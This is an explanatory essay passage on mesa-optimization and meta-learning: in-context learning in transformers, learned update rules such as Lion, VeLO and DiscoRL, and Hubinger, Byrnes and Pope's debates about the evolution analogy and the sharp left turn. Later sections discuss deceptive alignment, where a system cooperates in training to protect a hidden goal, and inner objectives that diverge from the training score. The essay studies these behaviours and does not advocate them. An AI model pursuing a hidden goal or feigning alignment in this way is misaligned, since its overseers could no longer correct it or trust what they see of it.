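*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with a limited set of tasks, each with its own hidden weights. The total number of training sequences was fixed, so a larger set meant fewer sequences per task. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer treated every problem as one of its training tasks and used the examples to infer which one. Its predictions were as good as possible on those tasks, but it could not solve new ones.

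When trained on many more tasks, the transformer could also solve new ones. The smaller models in the study began to do this at about 2,900 tasks. Beyond that, training went much as it did with an unlimited supply of tasks, and training for four times as long made little difference.

This result is surprising because the transformers could have achieved a lower training loss. The best strategy for any limited set of tasks is to assume that each problem comes from that set, but above the threshold the transformers learned a more general strategy. The outer score alone therefore does not explain why the general learner appeared, and the kinds of solution that a transformer finds easily must also have played a part.

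Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change in image classification. They made thousands of tasks from the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random matrix and shuffled the labels, so that a three might have the label 7. The transformer saw a series of scrambled images, each followed by its label, and had to predict each label before seeing it.

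As the number of tasks grew, the trained networks went through three phases:

- With few tasks, the network memorized them all. It did well from the first image, and further examples did not help.
- With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which of its training tasks it was facing. It improved with examples on those tasks but not on new ones.
- With at least 8,192 tasks, and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks.

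A network in the middle phase looks like a learner if researchers test it only on its training tasks. Better predictions after more examples therefore do not prove that a network has a general learning procedure.

In the last phase, the procedure even worked on other image datasets. The table shows accuracy on the 100th image after 99 examples. Guessing would score about 10%. All the networks that learned in context were trained only on tasks made from MNIST.

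| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, learning in context | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |
| LSTM, learning in context | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |

The transformer learned faster from these few examples than gradient descent did, although it did poorly on photographs. The LSTM did badly mainly because it had too little memory. Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network and found that the amount of information a network could carry from one example to the next predicted its performance better than its number of weights did.

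The learner also took a long time to appear. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the network became slightly worse at new tasks because it was memorizing small biases in the training data. Stopping the run at 30,000 steps would have suggested that no learner was going to emerge. Training on more tasks made the plateau longer, so a run with too many tasks could reach its 50,000-step limit before the learner appeared.

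Larger batches shortened the plateau, as did replacing Adam with a rule that, like Signum, uses the sign of the averaged gradient. Using the same label order in part of every batch removed the plateau. The network memorized this part first and then went on to learn in general. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language also contains easily memorized patterns that help a model get started.

The thresholds of 2,900 and 8,192 tasks come from different problems, networks and training lengths, so neither is a general constant. In both studies, the networks shift from using stored answers to learning as the variety of tasks increases.

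### Learners that fade

A learning algorithm that emerges inside a network can later disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data where a network could either work out the right answer from examples in the input (in-context learning) or store it in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, but as training continued, it faded and stored answers took over, while the training loss kept falling. This happened in networks of several sizes and on several datasets.

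The outer loop was still reducing the loss when the learner disappeared, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. As with the simulated foragers in a stable world, learning lasted only while it offered an advantage over fixed knowledge. The regression study had too many tasks for storing answers to be an easy alternative to learning, which may be why longer training did not remove the learner there.

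How long researchers train a network can affect the result as much as what they train it on. Kirsch and colleagues could have missed a learner if they had stopped training too early, as could Singh and colleagues if they had tested the network only at the end of training.

### MesaNet: building the learner into the network

If fitting a small model to the input is useful, engineers can build that step into the network instead of relying on training to produce it. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* presents the mesa-layer, an attention layer that does this. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer predicted the paper's artificial sequences better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers. But the original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which made it too slow to train on large amounts of text.

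von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, solved this problem. Their version also fits a linear model that predicts values from keys, but it can process many positions at once. At each position, it finds the model with the lowest total squared error on everything read so far. Older items can count for less, and a small penalty keeps the model's weights from growing too large.

The two earlier examples, (1, 3) and (2, 6), show how this differs from a gradient step. The layer keeps two running totals: the sum of value × key (3 + 12 = 15) and the sum of key × key (1 + 4 = 5). Without the penalty, the best weight is 15 / 5 = 3, and the prediction for the new input 4 is exactly 12. Linear attention keeps only the first total, so it needs a learning rate and several layers to get close.

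In a real network, the second total is a matrix, and dividing by it means solving a set of equations. The layer does this with conjugate gradient, a standard method that improves its answer step by step. It can stop once the answer is accurate enough, so the amount of computation depends on the text. With no steps, the layer reduces to linear attention.

The researchers trained language models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. At every size, MesaNet predicted held-out text better than several recent recurrent designs, and at least as well as a transformer with the same basic structure. One of those recurrent designs, DeltaNet, updates its internal model with the delta rule, which Chalmers's search rediscovered in 1990. MesaNet needs much more computation than the other recurrent designs, because each solver step takes about as much as a full pass of linear attention.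 It was also worse than transformers at retrieving specific details from earlier in the text.

MesaNet builds in the kind of inner learner that arose through training in the earlier experiments. Its designers chose the internal model, the error it minimizes and the method for minimizing it. Training on text determines only what the keys, values and queries contain, how quickly the layer forgets and how strong the penalty is. MesaNet's good results show that fitting a linear model to the context helps to predict text, but they don't show that training would produce such a learner on its own.

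## What the experiments say about evolution and inner goals

Evolution is the standard example of an outer loop that produced something with goals of its own. It selected for reproduction, but the humans it produced pursue food, friendship and much else, sometimes at the expense of reproduction. Some AI researchers expect training to repeat this pattern. They claim that selection for performance tends to produce a system that optimizes internally, and that this system's goal may differ from the outer score. The experiments provide much more evidence about the first claim than about the second.

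### When selection should favour an inner optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues express their budget argument for the first claim as a formula. P is the training budget in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in the running, and N is the number of situations that need different responses. If a built-in search procedure contributes x bits in every situation and costs f(x) bits to build, each situation gets:

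(P − f(x)) / N + x

Without the procedure, each situation gets P / N. For any total budget P of at least f(x), the procedure is worth building when N is greater than f(x) / x. In the earlier example, a procedure that provided 20 bits took 300 bits to build, so it is worth building when there are more than 15 situations. The formula assumes that the situations have nothing in common and that f(x) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model.

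They give several other reasons to expect an inner optimizer. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a search that prefers short programs might find the general method even if it trains on only one maze. A system that predicts people has to reason about what they are trying to achieve, and it could reuse that ability to pursue aims of its own. Memory also makes an inner optimizer more likely, because the optimizer can use it to store intermediate results.

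Other conditions make an inner optimizer less likely. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search adds nothing. A penalty on running time favours ready-made responses rather than search. Engineers can also build a search into the system, as they do in chess programs, which leaves less for a learned search to contribute. Training may also fail to find an optimizer, because most training methods make small improvements, and a large part of an optimizer may need to be in place before it helps at all.

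The experiments tested several of these conditions, though for learning instead of planning. Task variety mattered in AutoML-Zero, which stored the answers when given one task but learned when given a hundred, and in transformers trained on different numbers of tasks. Memory mattered in the image-classification experiments by Kirsch and colleagues. Learners were also difficult to reach. AutoML-Zero's basic search never beat its reference network, and the simulated foragers needed a compulsory learning period at the start. The argument from short programs has less support. In the transformers that Singh and colleagues trained, stored answers eventually replaced in-context learning, although a general method seems more compact.

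Some recurrent networks use their memory to learn which arm of a bandit problem gives the most reward. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered them the closest that any research had come to a mesa-optimizer. Researchers have not shown that these networks compare possible plans internally.

### Byrnes's case against the evolution analogy

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, accepts that training has an outer and an inner level but doubts that advanced AI will arise as the human brain did. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can deal with roughly the range of problems that people can.) Byrnes defines the analogy by three ingredients:

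- People write an outer algorithm, which searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people who look at the result cannot tell how it works or why it learns.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI, and it can work out hard new problems with the outer algorithm switched off.

He expects AGI to have at most two of these. If people do the design work, the outer loop only adjusts settings such as the learning rate. If the outer algorithm has to keep running, the system resembles a person, whose brain keeps changing its connections throughout life.

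Byrnes's main argument is that automated search works best when an algorithm takes little compute to run and is too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm meets neither because it may run on a supercomputer for weeks, and the principle behind it is often simple, as in gradient descent. If it took months to test whether each candidate could learn, engineers would study the failures and redesign the algorithm themselves instead of waiting for an automated search.

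Researchers have avoided much of this computation by using small proxy tasks. AutoML-Zero could test thousands of programs per second only because its tasks were tiny. But in the Lion search, programs kept improving on the proxy tasks while getting worse on larger ones.

Byrnes also argues that a learner inside a network would run inefficiently because the network can use only the operations its designers chose, mostly matrix multiplication. If the learner needs to sort a list, it has to imitate sorting with those operations, which could make it many orders of magnitude slower. A commenter on the post disagreed and expected a well-chosen architecture to run any algorithm that matters with much less than tenfold overhead.

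Linear attention can perform a gradient step with almost no overhead, because it already does the necessary multiplications, and training found that step readily. This fits Byrnes's point that networks run some algorithms far more efficiently than others, but it also means that a useful learning algorithm can be among the efficient ones.

Byrnes proposes "genome = code" as an alternative to the evolution analogy. In this analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code engineers write to train a model, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution, and they usually know which learning rule they wrote.

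In 2021, Byrnes could support this view by pointing out that people had designed every well-known learning algorithm. That is weaker evidence now that Google has used Lion commercially and DiscoRL has matched or beaten the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. But people designed AdamW and Muon, two of the leading rules for training language models.

### How many bits did the search choose?

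A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that he had ignored AutoML-Zero and the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, which found temporal-difference learning from random starting programs. Byrnes replied that people had already written almost all of that learner. Running it would take thousands of lines of human-written code, plus a loss function that contained at most 104 bits of information, because the search had fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ options. He said the search's designers had made sure that temporal-difference learning was one of those options. Co-Reyes and colleagues do say they wanted their language to be able to express existing algorithms.

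It takes only 104 yes-or-no answers, or 104 bits, to pick out any one of the 2¹⁰⁴ (about 2 × 10³¹) options. By comparison, a network with a million 16-bit weights can hold 16 million bits.

Byrnes does not show how he calculated the figure, but a rough count is possible. Each loss has up to 20 operations of 26 kinds. Choosing one of 26 takes log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, so 20 choices take 94 bits. Each operation also needs inputs. The first can read the state, action, reward, next state or discount factor. Each later operation can also read the results of all earlier ones, so the last has 24 possible sources. Choosing inputs adds about 74 bits if every operation has one input and 149 if each has two.

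The upper limit is therefore about 240 bits instead of 104. The real figure is lower, because many operations have only one input, some combinations are invalid, and different graphs can compute the same loss. Byrnes's figure may be too low, but correcting it would not affect the argument.

The other half of the argument concerns how much information an outer loop can supply. Co-Reyes and colleagues tested 20,000 programs. Choosing the best of that many random programs supplies log₂ 20,000, or about 14 bits. Evolution can supply more because it builds on earlier successes. In Chalmers's search, the delta rule was a 20-bit target. About a fifth of runs found it, although each run tested only enough strings to supply 15 bits by random sampling.

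AutoML-Zero's longest searches used much more compute. At top speed, 10,000 cores could test about 4 × 10¹³ programs in five days, which is equivalent to 45 bits of random sampling. The largest efficiency advantage that Real and colleagues reported for evolution over random search, a factor of tens of thousands, would add about 15 bits. The total of 60 bits is still far less than a trained network can hold.

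Lion also fits Byrnes's description. Its program had 12 working lines, and choosing one of 45 functions for each line takes 66 bits. Inputs and constants might raise the total to a few hundred. Much of the program came from AdamW. People could read the result, delete several lines and explain most of the rest.

VeLO does not fit, because its LSTM has more than a million weights in the connections between its 512 hidden units alone (four sets of 512 × 512). The outer loop could set so many because it compared pairs of training runs on tens of thousands of tasks and then adjusted every weight slightly, rather than choosing between finished learners one at a time. The meta-gradients in DiscoRL provide even more information, because they estimate a slope for each weight directly. Byrnes was right that one run of a learner is slow, but an outer loop can carry out many runs in parallel, and each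 can yield more information than which candidate won.

However, the number of weights exaggerates how much the search designed. Many of them may be redundant. Lu and colleagues replaced one learned network with a two-line formula and lost no performance. People also know why VeLO learns, because they give it the gradient, but they did not design how it varies the size of its steps.

DiscoRL is a stronger counterexample, because meta-training also determined what its agents should predict, and the researchers had to investigate what those predictions meant. But people supplied the reward, the agents' networks and the optimizer, so Byrnes's second ingredient is only partly present.

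*RLDISCOVER* (2026) shows how tightly the surrounding code can limit what a search discovers. A language model proposes changes to fixed slots in a reinforcement learning program. When the program is DQN, only three slots have any effect: how the agent encodes its observations, how it explores, and the loss for its value estimates. Changes to the policy loss slot have no effect because that slot never runs.

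On three simulated robots, the winning rule added something to clipped double-Q, an existing method that uses the lower of two value estimates. In each case the addition faded during training, leaving exactly clipped double-Q at the end. The search had found only a different way to begin training, though that may be useful.

### Was GPT-3 already a discovered learner?

Other commenters under Byrnes's post argued that a search had already found a learner, namely GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Byrnes had written that an AGI should be able to read a book and understand the subject better. GPT-3 could do this on a small scale by reading a 1,000-word article and then answering questions about it. One commenter suspected that Byrnes was in effect defining a learning algorithm as one that humans understand, which would make it unsurprising that humans had designed them all.

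Byrnes added a note to the post accepting that GPT-3 learns in a sense, but he doubted that this kind of learning could be enough for an AGI. GPT-3 can hold only a limited amount of text in its context, and he argued that it could not keep extending its knowledge without further training of its weights.

He also expected knowledge to conflict with learning. The more a model knows when it starts a task, the less it gains by learning during the task, so training does less to preserve its ability to learn. The fading of in-context learning in small transformers is an example. But language models can learn from their prompts even after training on huge amounts of text, so the conflict does not always eliminate the ability to learn.

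The commenter who questioned Byrnes's definition agreed that meta-learning had made little progress but treated this as evidence about how much computation a search would need. An inefficient search can still succeed. A fully automatic search for an AGI might be possible even if it took 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, a factor of 100,000, though these figures are guesses.

Part of the dispute seems to be about words. One commenter expected reinforcement learning to shape how future networks change their own weights. Byrnes replied that they might agree about what would happen. He would not call the process evolution-like if people had designed most of the learning algorithm and understood why it worked, even if a search had set hundreds of its details.

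In-context learning challenges Byrnes's view more than any of the searches for an update rule do, because nobody wrote the learning procedure or reserved a place for it. The disagreement is over how far such learning can go. The experiments with small transformers cannot settle this, because most tested only whether a network could fit simple patterns to a short sequence.

### Pope on learning that dies with the learner

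The evolution analogy also supports a prediction that researchers call the "sharp left turn": AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, and the training that made them behave well will no longer be enough. People who expect this often point out that human abilities grew very quickly while human biology hardly changed.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the leap in human abilities to culture, which preserves some of what each generation learns. Without culture, animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Evolution makes one small change to their genes, and the next generation starts again. Pope assumes two learning steps per second over a generation of 20 years, or about 1.2 billion learning steps for each step of evolution. If culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning,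 knowledge would grow about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add it.

On this account, humans leapt ahead because culture ended an enormous waste. AI training doesn't have this waste, since each step changes the same weights that the next step will improve. Pope argues that to recreate evolution's situation, developers would have to deliberately build an inner optimizer, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised.

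The searches for Lion and VeLO resemble evolution in one respect, because they discarded the models they trained and kept only the update rule. But VeLO's longest inner runs had 200,000 steps, about 1/6,000 of Pope's figure for a human generation. The developers also chose the models, the tasks and when each run stopped. Researchers use this wasteful process to find a better training method, and then train the model they want in a single long run.

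In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked whether gradient descent should be compared with natural selection or with the learning rule that natural selection gave the brain. Byrnes replied that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm for use within a lifetime, though some psychologists give such learning a smaller role. Charlie Steiner added that future AI systems might do a lot of meta-learning, in which case evolution could become the better comparison. VeLO and DiscoRL are early examples of such systems.

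Models that reason at length before they answer also weaken Pope's contrast. While reasoning about one problem, they can build up results that are lost before the next, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. However, training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also starts each problem with everything already in its weights, including what it has learned about human values.

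In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025), Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed predictions, though he still preferred "genome = code". But he thought Pope's explanation of human progress was incomplete, because people have to recognize which ideas are good and build on them, as well as pass them on. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without receiving any new data.

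Byrnes thought that the AI models available at the time could not do this to any significant degree, and a commenter on Pope's post raised the same objection. Byrnes expected that later systems would do it and discover options that had not existed during their training. Their behaviour in training would then be a poor guide to what they would do.

Byrnes makes the point without relying on evolution by telling a story about Ev, a designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to reproduce, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa, where they behave as she hoped, and then leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. Ev wrote and understood the learning algorithm, but that did not let her predict what humans would come to want.

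The story separates the question of how a learner is designed from the question of what it pursues, which the evolution analogy treats as one. Byrnes doubts that a blind search will design the learner, but he still worries about what a human-designed learner might pursue. *A lens on the sharp left turn* similarly treats too little supervision as the main source of danger. Ev was away for 100,000 years, while AI developers could watch their systems much more closely.

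Pope also rejects broader uses of the analogy. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he objects to treating the human leap as evidence of a coming AI leap, and to still using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development. The experiments partly support him, because their results varied with details such as the number of tasks, the length of training and the available operations, and a comparison that leaves out those details cannot predict much.

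### An update rule of one's own, an objective of one's own

An update rule determines how a learner changes, while an objective determines what counts as an improvement. A learner can have its own update rule and still take its objective entirely from outside. In the one-weight model, the same rule leads to a weight of 3 when the label is 6 and a weight of −3 when the label is −6. Similarly, if an engineer reverses the sign of every gradient and switches off weight decay, Lion will raise the loss instead of lowering it.

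Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why a mesa-optimizer might acquire a goal that differs from the outer score. Training selects a system for what it does, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp, and training rewards the light. A system whose goal is to press the button will behave exactly like one whose goal is to light the lamp, as long as the button is the only way to light it.

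A substitute goal can also save computation. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much simpler. Hubinger and colleagues argue that complex environments may favour such substitutes because they leave the system more time to plan.

Comparing the information each discovered learner receives with the score used to select it helps show whether the learner has such a goal.

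| Learner | Information it uses to improve | Outer score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero programs | The correct label for each example | Quality of predictions on validation examples |
| Lion | The gradient of a loss that people chose | Results of the trained model on a small task |
| VeLO | The gradient, the loss and the fraction of training completed | Training loss at the end of the run |
| DQNReg | The reward, through a loss that the search found | Average return over training |
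| DiscoRL | The reward and the agent's own predictions | Return |
| Recurrent bandit agents | The reward for the last action | Total reward over the task |
| Evolved robot controllers | Observations only | Reward, which the programs never receive |
| Transformers that predict sequences | Earlier items in the sequence | Error in predicting the next item |

The first three learners receive a measure of error, or the means to calculate one, from outside, so the search only had to find how to respond to it. By contrast, the evolved robot controllers receive no measure of how well they are doing. They adapt when a leg breaks, but a change in the rhythm of their observations is enough to explain this without assuming that they represent a goal.

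Lion adds a constraint to the objective it is given. Because of its weight decay, it minimizes the loss while keeping every weight within a fixed range. But people had already built weight decay into AdamW, from which the search inherited it, and engineers can change its strength or turn it off.

### Possible signs of a different inner objective

Several of the learning algorithms found by automated search contain constants that suited only the conditions of the search. One AutoML-Zero program used the length of a vector as its learning rate, which worked for small images but not for large ones. VAD-CFR, a game-playing algorithm that AlphaEvolve found, ignored the first 500 rounds of each 1,000-round test.

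These examples of overfitting show how a learner can come to depend on incidental features of its training, but they are weak analogues of a misdirected goal. The AutoML-Zero program simply got worse at classifying images, whereas an agent that pursues red things instead of doors remains skilled when the doors turn blue and uses that skill to reach the wrong objects.

VeLO can let the loss level off or rise for a while in the middle of a training run, then lower it sharply just before the planned end. This looks more like a preference, and it is exactly the behaviour that meta-training selected, because VeLO's outer score counted only the final loss. If an engineer wants a usable model halfway through, the mismatch is between the engineer's wishes and the outer score.

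Hubinger and colleagues call that an outer alignment problem. An inner alignment problem would be a mismatch between the outer score and a goal inside VeLO. When VeLO received the loss on held-out examples in place of the training loss, it responded to the held-out loss, which also counts against a fixed inner goal.

The searches for reinforcement learning losses come closer, because the outer score is the agent's return while the inner learner minimizes a formula that the search has written. The two objectives therefore differ by design. Agents trained with DQNReg scored highly, although minimizing its loss does not require accurate predictions and their value estimates did not converge to the true values. The best rules from the search that found DQNReg all had the same form, the squared error plus a constant times the value estimate. The constant was probably not finely tuned, because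 the search could only choose from a short list of numbers, such as 0.1 and 0.5, or multiply by a tenth.

The loss without a discount factor, which the search found on CartPole alone, is an even better parallel. It defines a different target from the standard loss, and in a task that never ends, the undiscounted total can grow without limit. As with the button and the lamp, the two objectives were indistinguishable during training.

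This is a real but very limited case of an inner objective that the outer score did not fully determine. People had reserved a place for the loss, could read what the search put there, and could replace it. The loss specifies how an agent corrects its predictions and does not itself plan or act.

Transformers that learn to predict sequences are a different kind of example, because no part of them was designed to hold an objective. They reduce the error of a small internal model on pairs of neighbouring items. On regression problems, they kept pairing neighbours even when the two items were unrelated, so they still fitted the model competently, but partly to meaningless relationships.

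Of these results, this is perhaps the closest to an inner objective that persisted after the task it suited had ended. But the objective was only a prediction error, and more examples largely fixed the problem. The first layer may instead have been following a fixed procedure that happened to supply the wrong data, in which case the objective never changed.

None of these learners shows signs of what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a system cooperates during training so that training will not change its real goal. Such a system would have to understand the outer score, care about what happens after the current task, and expect the pressure from training to end. Lion stores one number per weight and cannot represent any of this. VeLO receives information about how much of a run remains, but not about how the outer loop will change VeLO itself.

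A direct test for inner goals would train a learner in conditions where two objectives agree, then change the conditions so that they conflict. If the learner skilfully pursued the objective the outer score did not reward, researchers could look inside it for a representation of that objective, then alter the representation to see whether the behaviour changed too. Both steps are necessary because a simple habit can also look purposeful from outside. These projects measured whether a discovered rule still learned under new conditions, but none ran this test.
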